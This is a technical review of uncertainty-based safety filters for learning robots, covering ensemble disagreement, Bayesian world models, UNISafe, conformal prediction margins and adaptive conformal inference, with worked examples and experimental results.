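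A safety filter usually needs to predict motion. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network takes a state and an action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next state. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), each network also predicts the probability of a catastrophe, and the planner estimates risk as the share of networks whose predicted probability exceeds a cut-off β. A lower cut-off makes the planner more cautious. A cut-off of 0.75 worked best in the training environments, where caution was less necessary.

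### Separating noise from missing knowledge

Suppose two networks predict how far a block will slide when pushed. In one situation, both predict 5 cm with a variance of 1 cm². In another, one predicts 4.1 cm and the other 5.9 cm, each with a variance of 0.19 cm². If both networks have equal weight, the combined prediction has this variance:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

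In the first situation, the total variance is 1 + 0 = 1 cm². The networks agree, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, it is 0.19 + 0.81 = 1 cm². Each network predicts the distance precisely, but the networks disagree, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. A filter that used only the total variance would treat both situations alike.

### Early experiments

A robot that learns to avoid collisions needs examples of collisions. Kahn and colleagues wanted those to happen at low speed. They trained networks to predict from a small greyscale image and a planned sequence of movements whether the robot would crash, and raised the predicted probability where the networks disagreed:

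cautious crash probability = L(mean + λ · sd)

Here, mean and sd are the average and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and λ sets the degree of caution. If the raw outputs average −3, the crash probability without the extra term is 4.7%. Adding the term, with a standard deviation of 2 and λ = 1, raises it to 27%. The standard deviation has to come from the raw outputs because the logistic function can shrink large disagreements to almost nothing, as with raw outputs of −5 and −15, which both become probabilities below 1%.

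The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the robot's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the penalty for the same risk. The robot slows down in unfamiliar surroundings without needing a backup policy.

A simulated quadrotor learned to fly past an obstacle with fewer high-speed crashes when λ was above zero, although large values of λ slowed its learning. To check whether disagreement was informative or merely slowed the robot everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, while a constant of 100 made the quadrotor much safer but far worse at its task. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the drop in crashes alone, since any large enough penalty on speed would reduce crashes.

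The results on real machines were more modest. A quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions but took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, at a similar driving speed. The car eventually completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, with or without the uncertainty term. The car's figures come from only two experiments per setting, each with about 15 minutes of driving.

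*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests whether ensembles help an agent avoid familiar dangers in places it has never seen. In the first test, the agent had to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal without stepping in lava. A standard agent trained on 1,000 grids still stepped in lava on new ones. Averaging the scores of nine independently trained networks made this significantly less frequent. In one example, a single network gave its highest score to the move into the lava, but the average across all nine was highest for a safe move.

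A classifier that blocked actions it predicted to be catastrophic also helped. But when the agent had trained on more than 100 grids, adding the classifier reduced the share of new grids the agent solved, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

These gains did not carry over to CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five did not significantly reduce falls into the lava compared with a single agent. They suspect the delay between mistake and harm explains this. On the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after a wrong move, but in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and can't avoid it once in the air. A classifier that recognises only the last action before the harm can't prevent such a fall, whereas a safety value function is meant to reject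 the jump itself.

Disagreement was still somewhat useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates at each moment to predict falls on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead, although one step's warning is little use once an agent has jumped. The standard deviation helped less over a ten-step window, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

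### Bayesian world models for safe exploration

Later researchers used uncertainty to shape the policy itself. A Bayesian world model is a probability distribution over many possible world models, with more weight on those that fit the data. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, used one in an algorithm called LAMBDA. The agent must keep its expected total cost per episode, such as the number of collisions, below a fixed limit. LAMBDA approximates the distribution by fitting a Gaussian to the network weights that training passes through, a technique called SWAG that takes less memory and computation than an ensemble. It then improves the policy as follows:

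1. Sample several world models from the distribution.
2. Simulate the current policy in each model, from the same starting state.
3. Estimate the total reward and the total cost in each simulation.
4. Keep the highest reward and the highest cost, even if they come from different models.
5. Adjust the policy to increase that reward while keeping that cost within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 30. The average of 21 would pass, but LAMBDA uses 30 and has to change the policy. For reward, LAMBDA also uses the highest prediction, but this instead encourages the agent to try behaviour that may be valuable, which produces data on whether it is.

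In tests by As and colleagues, LAMBDA met the cost limit on all of Safety-Gym's SG6 tasks by the end of training. In these tasks, a simulated robot navigates among obstacles using first-person images. However, LAMBDA does not ensure that the agent stays within the limit while it learns. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) addresses this problem with CERL, an algorithm that chooses policies that are pessimistic about the world model's epistemic uncertainty.

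*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) added deliberate exploration. For a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm ignores the task. It considers only policies whose cost stays within the limit under every plausible model, and chooses the one likely to pass through the most uncertain states. It then pursues the task reward under the same constraint. The first phase enlarges the set that the agent can certify as safe, as the expanders do in SafeOpt.

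For Gaussian-process models, As and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. The cost actually incurred in a single episode can still exceed the limit. They also prove that ActSafe needs only a finite number of exploration episodes to find a policy within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The proof requires a bound on the RKHS norm, smooth dynamics and at least one safe initial policy. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

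ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety costs while exploring simulated pendulum and cart-pole systems. A version that planned using only the mean prediction was unsafe, though it ended with a higher reward.

For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the set of plausible models, but nothing ensures this when the set is a few trained networks. They also consider it impractical to keep an agent safe with an untrained network and no prior knowledge. They therefore let every agent first collect 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, without directly penalising unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe violated the cost limit far less than the other methods on Safety-Gym, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On a real robot, the initial data would have to be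 collected in a controlled setting where unsafe behaviour does no serious harm.

As and colleagues object to separate safety filters because a filter can keep an agent safe while making its exploration arbitrarily bad. It blocks dangerous actions but doesn't direct the agent towards informative ones. The objection is weaker when the data are already recorded and the robot only has to perform a task.

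### How UNISafe uses disagreement

Seo and colleagues designed their filter, UNISafe, for recorded data. It extends the latent safety filter by counting a transition with high ensemble disagreement as a failure, even if the predicted outcome looks safe.

The ensemble has ten networks for the Dubins car and five for the robot arm. Each takes a latent state and an action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. Seo and colleagues first train a single world model, freeze it, and then train the ensemble on its transitions. Training several complete world models would take more compute, and latent states that change during training are an unstable target. However, a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

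The ensemble scores the transition because the resulting state can be misleading. After a false jump out of an obstacle, the predicted state looks familiar, but the transition that led there is unlike any in the data.

The disagreement score u is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz

H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term represents total uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty, so the difference is epistemic. For Gaussian predictions, the score has an exact formula that is fast to compute. With two one-dimensional predictions whose means differ by d and which share a variance σ², it reduces to

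u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²))

If two networks predict slides of 4.1 and 5.9 cm, each with a variance of 0.19, the score is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for this formula. If each has a variance of 1, the score is only 0.33. The variance of the two means is 0.81 in both cases. The divergence therefore gives the same gap between predictions a lower score when the networks predict more noise.

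UNISafe adds the score to the latent state, which becomes the pair (z, u), where u belongs to the transition that led to z. It also replaces the failure classifier's margin l(z) with

margin = min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where ε is the disagreement threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. If l(z) = 0.5, κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.3, the margin is −0.3, so the state counts as a failure even though the classifier rates it safe.

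The filter then solves the safety Bellman equation with this new margin. The false jump out of the obstacle now has a negative margin, and the minimum in the equation keeps its value negative even if later states look safe. The maximum favours actions whose outcomes the ensemble agrees on, so the backup policy learns to avoid known failures and stay in situations that the data cover. In operation, the filter rejects an action if its disagreement score exceeds ε or if the predicted safety value is at or below a small threshold δ.

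### Setting the disagreement threshold

Seo and colleagues set ε by split conformal prediction, with whole trajectories as the calibration cases. For the block task described below, they used 100 held-out trajectories and allowed 5% of exceptions at each of two levels:

1. Within each trajectory, find the disagreement score that at most 5% of the transitions exceed.
2. Take the 96th smallest of these 100 scores as ε.

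If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least 95%, at least 95% of its transitions have scores at or below ε. For the Jenga test, which had only 30 calibration trajectories, Seo and colleagues lowered both figures to 90% and used the 28th smallest score.

A simpler rule uses the highest score in each trajectory, which requires every transition to stay below the threshold. Seo and colleagues found that this rule set ε too high, because a single noisy score could determine a trajectory's maximum. Unfamiliar transitions were then classified as familiar.

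The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter accepts, because the calibration set contains none. Engineers need experiments to find out whether the ensemble disagrees on those transitions.

### Tests on the Dubins car

In one version of the car task, the forbidden area was two strips along the edges of the map, and none of the 1,000 recorded drives entered them. The ensemble still identified the area well. Judged against the exact solution, UNISafe classified about 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe states correctly. Its backup policy kept the car safe in 96.7% of test drives.

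Seo and colleagues compared this with other measures of unfamiliarity. The variance of the predicted means, without any correction for noise, did nearly as well, with 93.8% of drives safe, which is unsurprising because the simulated car has little randomness. An ensemble of complete world models kept 92.5% of drives safe. A method that estimated how common each latent state was in the data, without considering the action, kept only 64% safe.

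A threshold ε guessed by hand could easily be off by 0.3, and the results were sensitive to errors of that size. When Seo and colleagues raised ε by 0.3, the filter passed 56% of unsafe states as safe, up from 5%. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter classified 15% of safe states as unsafe, up from 7%.

Another version tested how much the benefit depends on the data. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert drives, which never got too close to the obstacle to avoid a collision, and a varying number of random drives, some of which did. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly.

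| Random drives in the data | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

Without any examples of danger, the plain filter did no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, the two filters were equally accurate. The dip at 100 drives coincides with a slightly less accurate failure classifier, which affected the plain filter much more than UNISafe.

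With 50 random drives, Seo and colleagues also tested the backup policies from about 10,000 starting states where escape was possible. The plain filter's policy kept the car safe in 98% of them and UNISafe's in 97%. UNISafe did better in 181 difficult cases where the car started out facing the obstacle, keeping it safe in 82% of them, compared with 63% for the plain filter.

In this task, the car could avoid the obstacle by driving off the edge of the map, where there were no data but also no danger. To keep UNISafe from treating this as a failure, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. A robot with only a camera has no such information, and disagreement alone cannot distinguish an unfamiliar safe place from an unfamiliar dangerous one.

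### Tests with blocks and Jenga

In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The world model was trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions, with the same learned task policy. A run counted as incomplete if the arm neither succeeded nor failed within the time limit.

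| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incomplete | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted noise | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
| UNISafe with density estimate | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
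| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

UNISafe had a failure rate of 0.20, compared with 0.41 for the unfiltered policy and 0.30 for the plain filter. But its success rate was only slightly higher than the plain filter's, at 0.72 compared with 0.68, so most of the reduction in failures relative to that filter became time-outs. The filter trained only on successful runs completed the task almost as often as UNISafe, at 0.71, but failed more often.

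The variant that used the variance of the means had the lowest failure rate, 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the Jensen–Rényi version. That difference could be due to chance, and the variant also left 0.28 of its runs incomplete, compared with 0.08 for Jensen–Rényi. Among the runs that reached an outcome, it failed in 25% and the Jensen–Rényi version in 22%. The experiment therefore supports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because the robot finishes its task more often, but the failure rates alone do not favour the more complicated score.

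Seo and colleagues also tried two offline reinforcement learning methods that lower the values of actions absent from the data but don't measure uncertainty. Their failure rates were 0.33 and 0.41, no better than the plain filter's.

UNISafe's advantage over the plain filter was larger in harder conditions. When Seo and colleagues varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the task policy failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with the plain filter and 22% with UNISafe. They also tested a task policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. With the original blocks, this policy failed in 44% of runs without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with UNISafe. The plain filter made this policy less safe, presumably because it overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and sometimes used them as its backup. As before, many runs with UNISafe timed out (28%).

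Seo and colleagues also tested whether the task policy could learn enough caution without a filter. They trained a policy on recorded data and subtracted a penalty for disagreement from its reward. It failed in 63% of runs under normal conditions and 95% under hard ones. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas a filter rejects an action it judges unsafe regardless of the reward. The result is not direct evidence against ActSafe, which limits cost instead of subtracting a penalty.

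In the last test, a real robot arm had to pull one block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without knocking the tower over. The 720 training trajectories consisted of 480 successes, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions of 50 trajectories that had ended in a collapse, with each filter free to intervene. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter safety threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, to compensate for its inflated values.

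The replays show that UNISafe can interrupt a sequence of actions that would topple the tower. They do not measure how often the robot completes the task, because recorded actions cannot adapt to the filter's corrections. In separate trials with the filter active, a person steering the arm by remote control could still tilt and extract blocks. The tower's arrangement stayed the same throughout, apart from small shifts in block positions, and Seo and colleagues say the filter would not work reliably on a completely different arrangement.

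If disagreement about the backup policy's own action also exceeds ε, the filter has no reliable action available, so the robot halts and waits for a person. In demonstrations, the filter kept working when the target block was a new colour, but halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training images. This stopping rule relies on the same ensemble as the rest of the filter, so it cannot stop the robot when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

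## Conformal prediction, where held-out data set the safety margin

Conformal prediction sets the safety margin from the predictor's errors on held-out data, so it doesn't need a correct prior or an ensemble whose networks disagree when they are wrong. Gaussian-process guarantees depend on a norm that nobody can measure, and the networks in an ensemble can all make the same error. The conformal guarantee is the same however accurate the predictor is, but a less accurate predictor gets a wider margin.

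New cases still have to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and engineers have to choose which error to measure. Researchers have added safety margins to the predicted paths of other agents, to a learned value function, and to each of several filters that could take control.

### The predicted paths of other agents

A robot in a crowd has to predict where the people around it will go. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, trained a recurrent neural network to do this and used its errors as scores. For a prediction h steps ahead, the score is

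R_h = ‖actual position − predicted position‖

The margin C_h is a high quantile of the distance between predicted and actual positions over a set of calibration trajectories. The filter must keep the robot at least C_h + ε from every predicted position, where ε is the smallest safe distance. With ε = 0.5 metres and C_h = 0.8 metres, the robot stays at least 1.3 metres from each predicted position. If the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.8 metres, the actual distance is at least 0.5 metres.

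This filter is a neural network that takes the task policy's planned movements for the next seven steps and returns corrected ones, with no separate backup policy. The robot executes only the first corrected movement and then plans again. Strawn and colleagues trained the network to stay close to the original plan and penalized it for entering the margins. The penalty does not rule out violations, so their guarantee assumes that the network respects the margins.

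Strawn and colleagues tested the filter in 1,000 simulated runs among four other agents. A learned task policy had 49 collisions without the filter and 10 with it, and its time-outs fell from 14 to 8. The average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. A more cautious task policy had 3 collisions and 27 time-outs, and the filter reduced these to 2 and 15. When they replaced the conformal margins with ones from a Gaussian process, the robot kept further away from the other agents and needed 10.1 seconds to reach the goal.

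### Covering every step of a path

The margin must hold at every step, because a collision anywhere on the path is a failure. Pooling the errors from all steps, so that 100 trajectories of 20 steps yield 2,000 scores, would break exchangeability, as with the frames of a single drive. If a pedestrian turns unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong at that step and probably at all later ones, so the 20 errors carry much less information than errors from 20 separate trajectories. Errors also tend to grow as predictions reach further ahead, so the order of the scores carries information, which makes the rank argument invalid.

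Whole trajectories are exchangeable if engineers record them independently under the same conditions, and each can then supply one error for each time step. A controller that learns while it runs may not have such trajectories. *Neural Barriers* (2026) treats exchangeability as too strong an assumption for its time series, so it uses a variant of conformal prediction. The variant's interval starts wide, while the model is inaccurate, and narrows as data accumulate.

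With whole trajectories, the simplest way to cover a path is to calibrate each step separately and split the error budget between them. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, proved the theorem on which Strawn and colleagues rely. With n calibration trajectories, a horizon of H steps and a total budget α, the margin C_h is the k-th smallest error at step h, where

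k = (n + 1)(1 − α/H), rounded up

Each of the H margins fails with probability at most α/H. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities (the union bound), so the whole path stays inside its margins with probability at least 1 − α.

A 5% budget split evenly over 20 steps gives each step 0.25%. The formula then gives a finite margin only if there are at least 399 calibration trajectories. With exactly 399, k is 399, so the margin at each step is the largest error in the calibration data.

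The union bound is exact only if no two steps ever fail in the same trajectory. With a 5% budget split evenly over 20 steps, the chance of at least one failure would be 4.9% if failures were independent and 0.25% if they always occurred together. Prediction errors on a path tend to occur together, so the margins are wider than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated 20-step predictions of three simulated pedestrians on 2,000 trajectories with a 5% budget. In the test, 498 of 500 trajectories (99.6%) stayed inside all their margins, more than the required 95%.

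The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score, its worst step:

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_H R_H)

The threshold C is the k-th smallest of these scores, with k = (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and the margin at step h is C/w_h. If the worst weighted error is at most C, so are all the others, so the guarantee covers the whole path without splitting the budget. A 5% budget now needs only 19 trajectories. With 399, the threshold is the 380th smallest score, so 19 unusual trajectories can score above it without widening the margins.

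The weights w_h matter because prediction errors grow with time. Suppose errors are typically 0.1 metres at step 1 and 2 metres at step 20. With equal weights, the last step would determine almost every score, and the robot would have to stay about 2 metres from a pedestrian's predicted position even at step 1, an eighth of a second ahead. Weights of 10 and 0.5 put the two errors on the same scale. Engineers have to choose the weights on separate data, because the rank argument requires a scoring rule that does not depend on the calibration cases.

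Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights by optimisation to make the threshold as small as possible. They compared both approaches on simulated pedestrians with 20 steps and a 5% budget. Of 646 trajectories, they used 50 to choose the weights and the other 596 to calibrate. The table combines the average coverage over 100 random splits with the numbers from the formulas.

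| | Union bound | Worst step |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | 0.25% for each step | 5% for the whole path |
| Fewest calibration trajectories | 399 | 19, plus some to choose the weights |
| Threshold with 399 trajectories | Largest error at each step | 380th smallest score |
| Fewest trajectories with a 1% budget | 1,999 | 99, plus some to choose the weights |
| Coverage measured by Cleaveland and colleagues | 99.45% | 95.58% |

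Both methods achieved at least the requested 95% coverage, but worst-step scoring came much closer to 95% and produced significantly smaller margins. With about 600 trajectories, the union bound has to use the largest error at each step, as it does with any number from 399 to 798.

The gain was smaller in a test of predicting a fighter jet's altitude over 25 steps, although coverage differed by a similar amount (99.3% versus 95.3%). Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the errors in the pedestrian predictions include more extreme values. Such values affect a margin at the 99.75th percentile much more than one at the 95th.

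### Replanning and imagined paths

Safety margins are wide for distant steps, so a robot does better if it replans after every step. In Lindemann and colleagues' pedestrian test, replanning reduced the average value of the objective being minimized from 414 to 367. Safety then depends on each one-step prediction, because the robot executes only the first movement of each plan. But the allowed failure probability has to cover every step of the run, not just those in one forecast.

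This means the union bound requires a lot of calibration data for the crowd filter. Strawn and colleagues set a budget of 1% for runs of about 80 steps, or 0.0125% per step. The formula needs 7,999 calibration trajectories for that. They had 1,000, so it would return an infinite margin and the robot would have nowhere to go. They report finite margins, so the experiment must have used a larger budget per step than the algorithm prescribes. The drop from 49 to 10 collisions is still good evidence that the filter helps, but it does not confirm the stated guarantee. Scoring the worst one-step error of each run would have required only 99 trajectories.

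The guarantee for replanning also assumes that the planner always finds a plan that respects the margins. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at a crossing with four pedestrians, and had to let the planner relax the margins when it found no such plan. The car still broke the distance limit in only one of 100 runs.

Both teams assume that the robot's movements do not change how the other agents move. In the crowd test, however, the agents do react, because they run their own collision-avoidance policy. Strawn and colleagues grouped test trajectories by how close the agents came to one another and found nearly identical prediction errors in the three closest groups. This suggests that close encounters do not make the agents harder to predict, but it is not evidence that a new filter would leave their behaviour unchanged.

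More recent filters apply worst-step scoring to a world model's predictions. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) scores each calibration trajectory by the largest normalised error in any coordinate of the predicted pose at any step. The resulting margin forms a tube around the predicted motion, and a plan passes if the whole tube satisfies the safety constraints. However, the planner chooses from many candidate plans. The guarantee covers one plan produced in the same way as the calibration plans, not all the candidates at once. Choosing the candidate with the best predicted outcome tends to favour one whose prediction is too optimistic.

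*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on failures instead of prediction errors. The task policy proposes a sequence of actions for a robot handling a bottle, and the world model predicts the probability of a spill at each step. The score for each recorded spill is the highest of these probabilities in the sequence that caused it. The threshold set from these scores limits how often the shield accepts a new sequence that ends in a spill. Mootz and colleagues use the same kind of calibration for single actions. UNISafe also uses one score per trajectory, but doesn't take it from the worst step.

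### The level set of a value function

The filter's own value function can also have errors, which a margin on another agent's path doesn't account for. In theory, every state with a positive value is safe, but a learned function gives positive values to some states from which its backup policy fails. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore raise the threshold above zero and test the set of states above it (a superlevel set). They assume known equations of motion and use a neural network because an exact solution on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions.

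1. Choose a threshold and draw N random states whose value is above it.
2. Simulate the backup policy from each state and record the smallest margin to failure along the way. This is the score.
3. Count the simulations with a score of zero or less, which are the failures. Call this number k.
4. Find the smallest share p for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) (N choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The sum is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if a share p of the states were unsafe. If it is at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β over the random draw, no more than a share p of the states in the set are unsafe. With β = 5%, 100 simulations without a failure give p = 3.0%, and one failure raises p to 4.7%.

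The usual conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, whereas β limits the chance that the particular set they drew is misleading. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction and scenario optimisation, an older method from control theory, give the same bound. They also describe the safe share as following a Beta distribution, but for a set fixed in advance that share is one unknown number, so the distribution is best read as a source of confidence limits.

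Simulations take little compute, so the sample can be very large. In a nine-dimensional problem where three Dubins cars must avoid each other, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, so with 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of the set is unsafe.

An earlier method by the same two researchers allowed no failures, so one outlier could exclude a large region. Accepting some failures lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% but raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. The researchers set β to 10⁻¹⁶ for this comparison, which is small enough that engineers can try many thresholds on the same sample. By the union bound, testing a thousand thresholds raises the chance of a misleading result to at most 10⁻¹³.

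Calibration cannot make up for a poor value function. Lin and Bansal also considered a rocket that has to land while avoiding no-go zones, and required that at most 0.01% of the certified set be unsafe, which no threshold achieved. They then retrained the network to predict the simulation results, with a thousand times more weight on overestimates of safety than on underestimates. The certified volume rose from 0 to 0.19. For the three cars, whose value function was already good, retraining increased it only from 0.78 to 0.80.

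The bound applies to states drawn at random from the set and doesn't limit the share of errors near the set's edge, where the filter intervenes. The bound also requires a simulator that matches the real system.

*CPED-NCBFs* (2025) takes a similar approach to control barrier functions, another kind of safety function. A control barrier function is positive in safe states, and the controller limits how quickly it may fall so that it never drops below zero. *CPED-NCBFs* learns one as a neural network from expert demonstrations, then uses held-out data to bound how badly the network violates the required conditions in each region. This bound becomes the margin for training. A smaller margin could permit safety violations, while a much larger one would make the controller needlessly cautious.

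### Choosing among several filters

Training the same network twice from different random weights can produce one good filter and one bad one. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, trained five value functions in this way, each with its own backup policy, and calibrated them separately. For filter j and a state x, the score is

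s_j = max{0, V_j(x) − V*_j(x)}

Here V_j(x) is the predicted value, and V*_j(x) is the value that the filter's backup policy achieves in a simulation from x. Only overestimates of safety count toward the score. The margin q_j is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. If the calibration states and the new state are exchangeable, V_j(x) − q_j is a lower bound on the achieved value with probability at least 1 − α for each filter.

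At every step, the system computes the five lower bounds for the state that the task policy's action would lead to. If the highest bound is above zero, the system executes that action. Otherwise it uses the backup policy of the filter with the highest bound. An action passes if any one filter approves it, so disagreement among the filters is not treated as danger.

This rule weakens the guarantee because picking the highest of five bounds favours filters that happen to overestimate safety in the current state. By the union bound, the chance that the chosen bound is wrong could be as high as 5α, or 30% for α = 6%. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 6% would require calibrating each filter at α = 1.2%.

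Tabbara and colleagues tested the system on a simulated car that has to overtake a vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. They calibrated on 10,000 states, each from a different trajectory. The table shows the results of 50 runs per condition with α = 6%. A violation is a collision or a departure from the road.

| | Margin q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 46% |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
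| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, new choice at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, same choice until the danger passes | – | 6% |

The combined filter had violations in 8% of runs, which was better than the average of the five filters but not better than the best one. When it combined only filters 1 and 2, it had violations in 12% of runs, compared with 8% for filter 1 alone. Its advantage is that engineers do not need to know in advance which filter is bad, but the margins already identify it. They rank the five filters in exactly the same order as the violations, so an engineer could have chosen the best filter by picking the one with the smallest margin.

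Filter 2 had the widest margin and the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the margin triggered the backup policy too early, in states far from danger that were rare in its training data. A simpler explanation is that filter 2 was a poor model, which would account for both its large errors and its poor backup policy. Widening the other filters' margins by lowering α did not consistently reduce violations either, though 50 runs are too few to establish a trend.

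The paper acknowledges that the exchangeability assumption may fail here. The calibration states were collected with a switching threshold of zero, but the calibrated filter switches earlier and so visits different states. Even if the assumption held, one could infer little about a run of up to 200 steps from an error rate of 6% per state.

The second stage deals with both problems by testing the finished system as a whole. Engineers freeze the filters, the margins and the switching rule, run the system from new random starting states, and score each run by its smallest distance to failure. If k of N runs fail, a new run stays safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over possible test sets. Engineers can also apply the binomial bound from the previous method to the failure count. Both guarantees hold however the filters were trained or calibrated, as long as new runs start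 from the same distribution in the same environment.

Such a test needs many runs to establish a low failure rate. The best combined filter's two violations in 50 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 12%. Engineers would need 299 runs without a violation to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%, and they would have to start again after any change to the system.

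## Adaptive conformal inference, where errors in operation set the margin

A filter calibrated before deployment keeps the same threshold even if conditions change and the predictions get worse. Because a calibration made in advance may not stay valid, adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin during operation, widening it after an error and narrowing it after a success. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) calibrates a filter for interacting robots in advance, but describes adaptive methods as a promising remedy when the interaction itself changes the data.

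### The update rule and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method for any series of predictions in which the true outcome becomes known before the next prediction. It keeps a working miss rate α(t) alongside the target rate α. The threshold at step t is the score that a share 1 − α(t) of the past scores do not exceed. After each outcome, the working rate changes:

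α(t+1) = α(t) + λ · (α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted set and 0 if it fell inside, and λ is the step size. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. A lower working rate raises the threshold and widens the predicted set. Four successes cancel one error, so the working rate settles only when one prediction in five is wrong, the target rate α.

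The working rate can move slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the next prediction cannot be wrong and the rate rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction must be wrong and the rate falls. Each update changes the rate by less than λ, so it stays between −λ and 1 + λ.

The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

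α(T+1) = α(1) + λ · (T · α − number of errors)

Dividing by λT and rearranging gives

share of errors − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (λT)

Because α(T+1) lies between −λ and 1 + λ, the right-hand side is limited:

|share of errors − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + λ) / (λT)

The argument makes no assumption about how the data arise. It would hold even if an opponent chose every outcome.

With α(1) = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the bound is 0.85/(0.05 · T), or 17/T. After 1,000 steps it is 0.017, so between 18.3% and 21.7% of the predictions were wrong. After 20 steps it is 0.85, which permits any share of errors up to 100%. The constant 17 comes from the case of too few errors, which is harmless. In the dangerous case of too many errors, the working rate can fall only from 0.2 to −0.05, so the share of errors exceeds the target by at most 5/T. That still allows 45% errors in the first 20 steps.

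A larger step size λ makes the sets adapt faster but also makes them swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès show that the best λ grows with the square root of the typical change in the correct rate from one step to the next, but this typical change isn't known in advance. They used λ = 0.005 in their experiments, which would give a bound of 161/T with the same target.

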